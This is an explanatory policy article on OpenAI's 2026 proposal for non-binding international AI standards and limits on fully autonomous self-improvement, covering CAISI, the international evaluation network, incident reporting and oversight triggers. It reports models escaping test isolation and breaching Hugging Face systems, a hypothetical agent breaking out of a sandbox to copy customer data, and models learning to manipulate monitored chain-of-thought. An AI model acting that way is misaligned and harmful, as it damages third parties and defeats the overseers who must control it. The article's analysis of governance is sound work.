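# Non-binding international standards for advanced AI and limits on autonomous self-improvement

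## What technical standards and self-improving AI are

*Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a policy proposal that OpenAI published on September 21, 2026, mainly calls for two things. The first is for countries to share non-binding technical standards for frontier AI, leaving each government to decide whether to write them into law. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the companies that develop them. The second is for developers to hold back from fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors while no person directs, reviews or approves the steps. OpenAI said "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

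The claims fit together a little awkwardly, because governments could ignore the standards while developers would be told plainly that they "should not" pursue recursive self-improvement. Whether voluntary standards could hold anyone to that depends on what a technical standard is and what "recursive self-improvement" means, and people use both terms loosely.

### Standards, commitments, licences and treaties

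A standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, is based on consensus, and is approved by a recognised body. NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department, uses this definition in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). It comes from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Under this definition, a company cannot issue a standard by itself. In AI, a standard might specify how to test a model for dangerous abilities, or what counts as an incident and how soon to report it. Organisations mostly adopt standards because they find them useful. NIST considers this a strength, since voluntary rules can change quickly with the technology and adopters can fit them to their own circumstances.

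Three other kinds of document are also often called standards. Suppose a rule says that whenever an AI agent starts a training run, the developer must log it, and a person who understands the run must review the log within a day. The same wording can appear in all four kinds of document, but the position of a developer that ignores it is very different in each.

A technical standard is a rule that a standards body publishes. A developer may ignore it without explaining why, unless a law or contract refers to it. Auditors can check conformity, but only at firms that claim to conform.

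A developer that announces it will follow the rule has made a voluntary commitment and can be blamed for breaking it. But the developer can usually rewrite the commitment, and often checks its own compliance. One example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for managing the most serious risks of its models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the next challenge as making such practices work across organisations and jurisdictions, which is roughly what separates a standard from a voluntary commitment.

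A licence or approval requirement forbids an activity until an authority agrees to it. A developer would have to show a regulator its logging system before the first run, and a run without permission would be an offence even if nothing went wrong. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a report in Greek, OpenAI does not intend its proposed standards as a system of licensing, mandatory review before release or model approval. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* gives a slightly weaker paraphrase, which says the standards would not "automatically" create such requirements. On either reading, a government could still introduce a licence based on the standards.

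A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Its direct duties would normally fall on governments, which would then have to make their own developers comply, usually by passing a statute. If a laboratory broke the rule, other countries would complain to its government, and the treaty would determine the remedies.

### How a rule that binds nobody acquires force

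The most direct route is national law, and the European Union uses it systematically. Its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write "harmonised standards", which legislation then refers to. These standards are voluntary, but a firm that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, while a firm that doesn't must show compliance another way. According to NIST, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law because they have legal effects. CEN and CENELEC accepted a request from the European Commission to write harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, covering subjects such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight.

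OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compares shared safety principles among laboratories to building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives. That is an odd comparison for a voluntary scheme, because although private bodies in the United States write model building codes, builders have to follow them only when a state or city has enacted them. OpenAI also wants to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements, as Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has gone further. Kumari reported in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (2026) that he suggested company frameworks could eventually need to become widely mandated standards, meaning standards required by law, with auditors, governments or international bodies involved.

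A government that buys AI can require conformity with a standard in its contracts without a new statute, and a developer that wants the sale then has to conform. The weakness is that a developer can decline to bid. It could also build its most capable model for internal research and never sell it.

Insurers can similarly refuse cover to a developer that does not meet a standard, or charge it more, and a published standard gives them something to check the developer against. This works for losses that an insurer can price and pay, but works badly for a disaster large enough to ruin the insurer as well.

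In a negligence case, a court must usually decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a judge or jury may treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. This evidence is not conclusive, because a firm can act reasonably without meeting the standard or be found negligent despite meeting it. An American appeals court made the second point in 1932, when it held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court said that a whole trade may lag behind what prudence requires. Courts normally act only after someone has been harmed, which is too late to discover that an AI system has escaped control.

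All of these routes need a sound standard. NIST warned that a standard written before the science is ready may be unhelpful or even incoherent, and that one that arrives too late is also useless. Measurement was a particular gap. By June 2024, the main ISO/IEC committee on AI had published 28 projects, only three of which focused on measurement.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

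The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea behind recursive self-improvement (RSI) in a 1965 paper. He considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would then be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would be "left far behind". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

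The argument shows that the machine could take the next step better than people could, but it does not show that the step after that is no harder. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants disagreed on this point at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some expected each gain to feed the next until AI far surpassed people. Others thought progress could stall even as AI did more and more of the research, because the discoveries from a given amount of computing power would become too small to sustain it. Another possibility is that researchers keep finding that progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

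A further objection rests on Amdahl's law, from computer science. If AI takes over a share *p* of the research work and does that share *s* times faster, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If people keep a tenth of the work, *p* is 0.9, and the process can never run more than ten times faster, even if the AI finishes its share instantly. If people keep a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times faster. At *p* = 1 this limit disappears, though a shortage of computing power might impose another. Removing the last human step could therefore speed up research much more than removing the earlier ones, which is why a company in a race would be tempted to remove it.

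### A ladder of automation

Good's machine arrives fully formed. Actual automation has come task by task. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research as a ladder that runs from software engineering, through conducting experiments and having ideas for them, to strategy and leadership. For the purpose of rules it helps to redraw the ladder according to what people still do:

1. AI is a coding aid. A person decides what to build and how, and the AI supplies code. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* the company, which makes the Claude models, recalls that its staff at first had chatbots generate short snippets and copied them into text editors.
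2. AI runs set experiments. A person fixes the goal and the measure of success, and the AI does the rest. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.
3. AI chooses the experiments. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents received an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result, Anthropic cautions, did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.
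4. AI produces a successor with no human step. It decides what to work on, does the work and trains the next model, which starts again.

A company can be on different rungs for different projects. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) is on the second rung because it carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

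Progress toward full automation may be hard to see from outside. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for generating research ideas or for strategy, and they warned that evidence of progress on the hardest tasks might appear only shortly before full automation. Anyone who wants a measurement to trigger a halt before that point has to account for this.

### Which rung people mean by RSI

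The Associated Press found that leading companies define "recursive self-improvement" differently, according to Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’*. Some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others count only AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously. In the most basic form, people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the agency that this form has gone on for years.

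Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and says no one has reached that point yet. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic describes the prospect as each Claude building the next "without human involvement". Scientific American, reporting on the same Anthropic post, wrote "with little human input", which loosens the definition by allowing some human involvement.

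OpenAI uses RSI for the whole process in which AI systems take on a growing share of the work of developing later ones, and adds "fully autonomous" or "full" when it means the end point. This usage is handier because it distinguishes the two. Thickstun's claim that RSI has been under way for years and OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous RSI is not happening today can then both be right.

OpenAI's proposed restriction applies only to the fourth rung, so it would not affect the company's own research plan as currently worded. In October 2025 the goal was a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI instead expects AI to do a significant fraction of the research by that date "in tandem with our own researchers", which is below the fourth rung.

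Some of the danger may also arise before AI research is fully automated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before then. OpenAI fears that people will be unable to oversee research they no longer understand, which could happen even while they are still involved. If a reviewer has an hour to read a training plan and approves it without being able to follow it, her approval still counts as a human step. A restriction on the fourth rung would therefore have to specify how much a reviewer must understand before her approval counts. A technical standard could in principle do that, but in 2024 NIST listed the arrangement of work between people and AI among the subjects that still needed significant foundational research before they could be standardised.

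## OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for US-led standards

OpenAI wants governments to settle such details together, with the United States in the lead. It published its proposal on a Monday, two days before its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the UN Security Council and three days before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was due at the White House. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) noted that several industry leaders had just called for a coordinated slowdown. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the company asked for global standards for frontier models in general and self-improving AI in particular.

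### Three problems between countries

Countries are writing their own tests, reporting duties and definitions of an AI incident. OpenAI's first argument for acting internationally is that these differences make it harder to compare risks or respond to threats that cross borders, according to NDTV Profit. A developer might have to run five versions of one test for five governments, and a regulator might still be unable to tell whether a model that passed abroad would pass at home.

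The same gap exists between companies. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether a developer's safeguards work or to compare them across models. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks and how often their safeguards block harmless questions. That rate matters because a filter that refused every question about biology would stop all the misuse but would also block students asking for help with homework.

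OpenAI's next problem is collective action, since a country that is cautious alone puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the same problem among companies, whose executives and researchers increasingly see a race they can't safely slow on their own.

How much shared standards would help depends on how the competing countries value each outcome. Suppose two countries each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a result worth 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, the one that holds back gets 0. If the one that races gets 2, a country does best to hold back whenever it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same, and trustworthy measurements from the other's laboratories could persuade it to. But if racing alone is worth 4, racing is the better choice whatever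 the other does, and better measurements won't change that unless there is also a penalty. OpenAI's plan includes measurements but no penalty, so it suits the first case. Even there, a measurement could backfire by revealing that a rival is close to full automation.

The remaining problem is expertise. A handful of countries hold most of the knowledge needed to build frontier models, and a government without it must take a developer's test results on trust. A published method would at least let that government ask whether the developer had followed it. OpenAI says the Appia Foundation, a standards effort it backs, will similarly help institutions "trust each other's work". According to InfoCom's account of OpenAI's proposal, the three problems concern open models as well as closed ones. Anyone can download an open model's trained parameters, so the model may be in wide use in a country before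 anyone there has tested it.

### CAISI and the ten institutes

OpenAI would build on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. Besides the United States, OpenAI names ten countries, according to Constantin: Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. Standard setting would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and through industry bodies in each country. OpenAI also points to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which CAISI set up in 2024, according to InfoCom.

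The institutes have mostly tested models and compared methods. A standard in the strict sense needs approval from a recognised body, so the network would have to pass its work to an organisation such as ISO or adopt its own approval procedure. The voting rule would matter a great deal, because a veto for every institute would let the most reluctant member decide how strict the standards are, and the other institutes would have little reason to call the standards international if CAISI decided alone.

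Germany and France are on the list, but they don't fully control their own AI rules because the EU's AI Act already governs the most capable models sold there. China, which has frontier developers, is not on the list. It might take part through direct talks with Washington, which OpenAI's post welcomes, according to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026).

Six days before the proposal, OpenAI said it was working with other large developers on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the planned body as modelled on the US financial regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. If such a body represented the American industry in the network, the companies would help write the standards for their own conduct both at home and abroad.

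### What the standards would cover

Capability benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models. For these, OpenAI suggests standards on measurement, human oversight and incidents.

The measurements would track progress relevant to recursive self-improvement and the amount of autonomous research inside a company. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US law published on June 2, had already outlined how such figures might reach a government. CAISI would develop the methods with companies, academics and other countries. Developers would share their figures with CAISI, and outside assessors would periodically check them using its methods. CAISI would then tell policymakers whether safeguards were keeping pace. Much of this research never leaves the company, so a regulator who examined only finished products would miss it.

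The oversight standard would identify the automated research processes that should trigger immediate human review. Plausible triggers include an agent editing the program that monitors it or starting a training run larger than anyone had approved. The word "immediate" leaves open whether the process has to pause during the review. If a system starts 200 experiments an hour and a review takes half an hour, the system will start another 100 before the review ends, unless the standard also calls for a pause.

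Many laboratories monitor a model's chain of thought (CoT), the text in which it works through a problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI's evaluations indicate that models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and are becoming more capable without writing it out. A standard that relied on that text could therefore become outdated even while every company complied with it.

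The incident standard would set common severity levels and the thresholds for reporting. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*) that the standard should cover incidents in pre-release testing as well as in the real world. OpenAI also wants secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to exchange warnings about vulnerabilities and threats.

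An incident in July 2026 prompted the proposal. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI called the incident a preview of the risks of self-improvement, but said self-improvement had not directly caused it. Exame reports that OpenAI believes a common protocol would have helped people handle the incident better.

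One possible starting point is a framework that OpenAI is developing itself. On September 9, Lehane wrote that it would cover the reporting of "consequential misalignment incidents" and the systematic monitoring of the company's frontier models, including when its own staff use them. He used "misalignment" to mean that a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries, which requires neither consciousness nor malice. He described the framework as a company-led effort and hoped it would inform federal reporting rules. OpenAI mentioned it in the international proposal on September 21.

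### One incident under two national schemes

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the reporting problem, a developer in country A tests an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) in a closed environment. The agent finds a flaw in the network settings, reaches the internet and logs in to a company's server in country B with a leaked password. It copies forty files, one of which lists 3,000 customers. The developer notices after six hours and shuts the agent down. No service fails and nobody loses money.

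Country A requires reports only on deployed models, so the developer files nothing, because this model was still in testing. Country B ranks incidents by the personal data exposed, and its form has no question about AI, so the company that owns the server reports a minor breach by an unknown intruder. If another agent from the same developer does the same thing in country C a month later, nobody there has any reason to connect the two incidents.

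Now suppose all three countries adopt a shared scale, also invented, that ranks what the agent did and how hard it was to stop:

1. The agent tries to leave its permitted environment, but the controls hold.
2. It gets out but stays within the developer's own systems.
3. It enters someone else's system, and the developer regains control within a day.
4. It does lasting damage outside, or stays out of control for more than a day.
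5. It disrupts essential services, or nobody can regain control.

The case is now level 3 in both A and B, whether or not the model was still in testing. Suppose also that a developer must report any case at level 3 or above to its own institute within a day, and that institute must alert the rest of the network. The institute in B can then match the developer's report with the server owner's, and the institute in C knows what to look for.

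Country A's original rule resembles one that OpenAI suggested. OpenAI's June blueprint asked for reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", which might not have covered a break-in during an internal test. By September, after the Hugging Face incident, Lehane wanted a further duty during development and evaluation. If a model bypasses another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys that organisation's protected systems or confidential information, the developer should promptly notify those affected in writing. That would help the server's owner in the invented case, but country C still wouldn't be notified.

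Governments could dispute the choices behind even a shared scale. The customers on the copied list may care most about the harm, whereas someone studying loss of control may care more that the agent got out at all, because a stronger model might do the same and be harder to stop. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events by both damage and difficulty of containment. Its "bounded" grade covers events that cause great damage or suffering and are difficult but not impossible to contain, and its "strict" grade covers human extinction. These grades may suit disaster planning, but the invented case falls below both, and the Hugging Face break-in probably does too. A reporting scale needs most of its detail at the lower end, where incidents are more common and people can learn from them while the harm is small.

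Agreeing on an incident's level would not oblige anyone to act on it. Country A could read the level 3 report and let the tests resume immediately. A country that adopted the scale would also tend to record more incidents than one that did not, so honest reporting might make it look less safe.

### No licences and no penalties

OpenAI rules out licences, mandatory prerelease review and approval requirements, so a developer that ignored a standard would face only what its own government had chosen to impose, if anything. Constantin reports that OpenAI compares this approach to those used in aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority.

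In July, Altman had proposed a stronger incentive to comply. In an opinion piece for the Financial Times, he called for a US-led forum that would make AI technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports. A country that broke the rules could presumably lose access. In the earlier example, this would reduce what a country gains by racing alone, and it might make restraint worthwhile even where information alone would not. The threat of losing access would do little to deter a country that could build comparable models itself. Press accounts of the September proposal mention no such reward for taking part.

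### The argument for US leadership

OpenAI says that the United States is "well positioned to lead" because it is at the forefront of AI development and has influence in global finance, trade, defence and technology networks. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* quotes the company's warning that the alternative is to watch a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system take hold". OpenAI adds that US leadership would help determine whether advanced AI strengthens the networks that the country and its allies already have.

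More practically, the June blueprint argues that testing some dangerous capabilities requires classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence. The federal government has all of these, and no private company can replicate them. This is a good argument for CAISI as a testing body but a weaker one for CAISI as the coordinator of an international standard, because other governments can't easily check results that depend on American secrets.

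OpenAI also says that the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models. But in the blueprint it asked for stronger export controls and investment to preserve America's lead in computing power, and described that lead as a frontier safety strategy in itself. A government subject to those controls has reason to doubt that the leading country will be neutral. Exame reports that Chinese state media had already described a September call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development as a disguised attempt to hold China back.

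The US and Chinese governments may still need part of what OpenAI proposes. On the weekend before OpenAI's post, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that reached the level of a national security risk, according to Curi. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) mentions a possible hotline. This would work only if both sides agreed on which incidents reach that level, and they could borrow a severity scale for that purpose without accepting US leadership.

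### Why duties at home and none abroad

OpenAI asks for much more in US law. Its June blueprint would require the largest developers to evaluate severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents, secure unreleased models and hire an independent auditor every year. It would also protect whistleblowers and set enforceable consequences for violations. Congress would base the federal law on the state laws of California, New York and Illinois, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", and would then override state laws on the same frontier risks.

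| | OpenAI's blueprint for US law, June 2026 | OpenAI's international standards, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | Congress, with CAISI developing the methods | CAISI, other institutes and industry bodies |
| What triggers it | Release of a highly capable model, with periodic assessments above a capability threshold | Review triggers and reporting thresholds, still to be written |
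| Who checks | CAISI, assessors it certifies, and auditors | Whoever each country chooses |
| What follows a breach | Enforceable consequences, which Congress would define | Nothing, unless a country makes it law |

Under the blueprint, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI seems aware of this risk, since it wants CAISI to have the money and expertise before the requirement begins.

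Shreeya Deshpande, a senior analyst at the research firm Everest Group, called this "a credible middle path between voluntary commitments and licensing", as quoted by longform.social. She added that it would depend on CAISI's technical capacity, the quality of independent assessment and the strength of enforcement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought the blueprint's priorities conflicted but called it "an excellent start" in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He strongly agreed with concentrating responsibility in CAISI and avoiding a concentration of power in the National Security Agency.

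OpenAI thus asks Congress to make prerelease review mandatory, but says the international standards would not be a mandatory review. The two positions are compatible if the standards specify how to run a test and national law determines who must take it. Congress can pass such a law for the United States, but a binding international rule would need a treaty, and each state would have to consent to it.

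Another of Lehane's reasons for starting at home is that the United States needs credible standards of its own to lead abroad. On September 9 he said that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". That argument also applies internationally, and Lehane wrote that failures of the most capable systems could have consequences far beyond the country that developed them. A voluntary international standard seems to reflect what OpenAI thinks governments could agree on more than what the danger it describes would require.

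The arrangement also suits OpenAI commercially. A single federal law would replace differing state laws on frontier risks. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* argues that a clear and predictable review process can be a route to timely release rather than "an unpredictable bottleneck". Abroad, if ten governments each required their own review before sale, OpenAI would face ten possible delays. The company would therefore have reasons to prefer the proposal even if it made no one safer, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

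The two September documents differ most on when development should slow or stop. On September 9, Lehane said governments should establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". He wrote that developers should meet those bars even if doing so slows the growth of capabilities. The three areas the press reported on September 21 include triggers for human review but no level at which work must slow or stop. In part II of its blueprint, OpenAI said it would soon share concrete proposals on pacing, which means holding the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can match.

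### Objections to the proposal

OpenAI's September post calls for limits on self-improving AI even as it lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. It also lists working with that researcher on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". According to Fortune (2026), some researchers think self-improvement could produce a breakthrough in alignment, but many safety experts fear that alignment would not keep up with the other capabilities.

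OpenAI says it wants automated researchers to work under human supervision and to make each generation safer and easier to control than the last. In November 2025, it was already saying that safety research should inform global decisions, such as whether to slow AI development so that people could study systems capable of recursive self-improvement (Rediff, 2025). In an essay published by OpenAI, Pachocki wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that he believed broader interventions were required.

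Because of the collective-action problem, a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone that it would be reluctant to follow alone, so the charge of hypocrisy is inconclusive. How much the rule would restrict OpenAI matters more. It covers only fully autonomous self-improvement, and OpenAI's current research plan keeps people involved. Business Today quotes further conditions, that any decision to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices", but does not report who would decide that they had been met. Until someone has that authority, OpenAI would give up little that it says it wants to do now.

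The press accounts also mention no deadline for a first standard. OpenAI expects AI to do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years to write, so one begun in September 2026 would be finished well after that date. A network of institutes might work faster, particularly if it began with incident reports and left the harder problem of measuring self-improvement until later. Lehane answers worries about delay by saying that companies can start a voluntary effort now, "with or without government support", and that waiting too long is a greater risk than an imperfect first step. This is reasonable for practices that a company can adopt by itself, such as incident reporting, but it helps much less with the collective-action problem between countries, which requires other countries to act too.

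OpenAI's influence over the measurements is the harder objection to answer. The company has offered its own misalignment framework as a model for reporting, but the framework covers only "consequential" incidents, and that word is open to interpretation. Developers know more than anyone else about how much of their research AI is doing, so their advice is hard to do without, but they also have an incentive to prefer measures on which they already do well. According to Constantin, OpenAI says that the work should include consultation with developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics. In his September 9 post, Lehane acknowledged that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules today and said that democratically accountable standards and independent verification should replace that system. Consultation alone wouldn't achieve this, because the institutes would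 also need enough staff, money and access to write tests that OpenAI might fail.

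## The government institutes that would write the standards

The institutes have spent almost two years learning to test AI models in comparable ways. That is good preparation for writing standards, but it is a different job. CAISI, which OpenAI wants at the centre, has far less money than its British counterpart, and the White House often acted without it during 2026.

### From safety institutes to measurement science

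The US Commerce and State Departments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a conference in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The members planned to work on the risks of synthetic content, tests of foundation models and risk assessments for advanced systems, according to the American National Standards Institute's report *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

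After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. OpenAI is therefore asking the United States to lead through a network that Britain coordinates.

The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eight of the ten countries on OpenAI's list are members in their own right. Germany is represented only through the EU, and India is not a member, so it would have to join or follow standards it had no part in writing.

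Some of the institutes are national agencies, while others are independent research organisations or university partnerships, as the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* points out. A university partnership could help write a good test but could not commit its government to using it.

The network finished its first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time its members met in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the document advises outside evaluators on setting the purpose of a test, choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and recording what happened. It also covers capability elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give. A model with better tools or more attempts may score much higher, so a test run with little effort can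 make a dangerous model look safe. The subjects AISI lists all concern how to measure, and do not include how high a score should be before a developer has to act.

Individual institutes have written about questions the network has not settled. Canada's institute wants evaluators to be open about their methods but to withhold sensitive details of tests on weapons and hacking, because publishing them could help attackers and let the test questions leak into training data. That is sensible, but a government cannot repeat a test it is not allowed to see, so the institutes would need a secure way to share the details with each other. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a result would change. Evaluators of self-improvement have no good answer yet, because OpenAI's proposal does not link any measurement to a decision to slow or stop.

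Some of the work towards standards is bilateral. On July 8, 2026, the Canadian and Korean institutes agreed to support interoperable standards for evaluating frontier AI, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Myuhng-Joo Kim, who runs the Korean institute, described it "not as a regulator but as a sherpa".

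### Getting the same result in different countries

The network's joint tests show that a shared standard would have to specify how models are tested in detail. In a pilot for the 2024 launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They looked at its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results, as could the choice of company hosting the model.

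In 2025 Singapore led a larger exercise on languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu, and tested two open models with them. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. People and an AI model both graded the answers, and the AI grader's reliability also varied by language.

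A standard that named the prompts and the model but not the grader would allow misleading comparisons between languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 prompts in English and 10 of 100 in Kiswahili, and the AI grader flags nine of the harmful English answers but only five of the Kiswahili ones. The evaluators would then report a failure rate of 9 per cent in English and 5 per cent in Kiswahili, and Kenya's regulator would conclude that the model was safer in Kiswahili, although it was equally unsafe in both.

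A third exercise moved on to agents, with tasks on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Because tests of agents were so new, the participants concentrated on how to run them and did not try to rank the models.

Language probably matters less in tests of self-improvement, since much of the work is code, but where the model is hosted would matter more. In the pilot, each institute could run the same open model. The models that do a company's research may be unreleased and run only on the company's own computers, so a second institute could check the first one's result only if the company gave it access too.

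### What CAISI may do

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. It has since been renamed again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its duties. It is the main point of contact in government for AI companies and helps them develop voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also examines foreign models for backdoors.

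In those tests, CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Self-improvement is not listed, though OpenAI would give CAISI a leading part in measuring it. It would also fit awkwardly in that category, because the main worry is about something that has not happened yet.

CAISI's duties abroad are a bigger obstacle. It is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for super intelligence. OpenAI says the standards should favour no country, but foreign officials could cite CAISI's mandate as a reason to doubt that they would.

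CAISI needs a company's consent to access its models. It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release and do joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and it renegotiated its earlier agreements to match its new priorities. A House Science Committee (2026) bill text dated June 16, 2026 would have CAISI's director set up a process for such agreements, but they would remain voluntary.

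No one has to act on what CAISI finds, either. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI had only a peripheral part in these decisions, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, with little effect on the outcome.

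The White House removed CAISI's new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April, four days after he started. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd raised concerns about the reported restriction in a letter to two White House officials on June 26 (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Publication matters especially for OpenAI's plan, because other countries would struggle to adopt a method without seeing its results.

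More recently, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might get test results to decision-makers, but it would also make it harder to present CAISI abroad as a technical body somewhat independent of politics.

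### The case for $84 million

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in the 2026 fiscal year. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Britain's institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of the work that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI. It estimated that a "limited" CAISI would need $26 million a year and an "equipped" one, able to do all of that work, would need $84 million. The larger budget includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. Another $10.2 million covers sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry, and $3.5 million is for bringing experts into government.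 The rest pays for support staff, computing and contracts.

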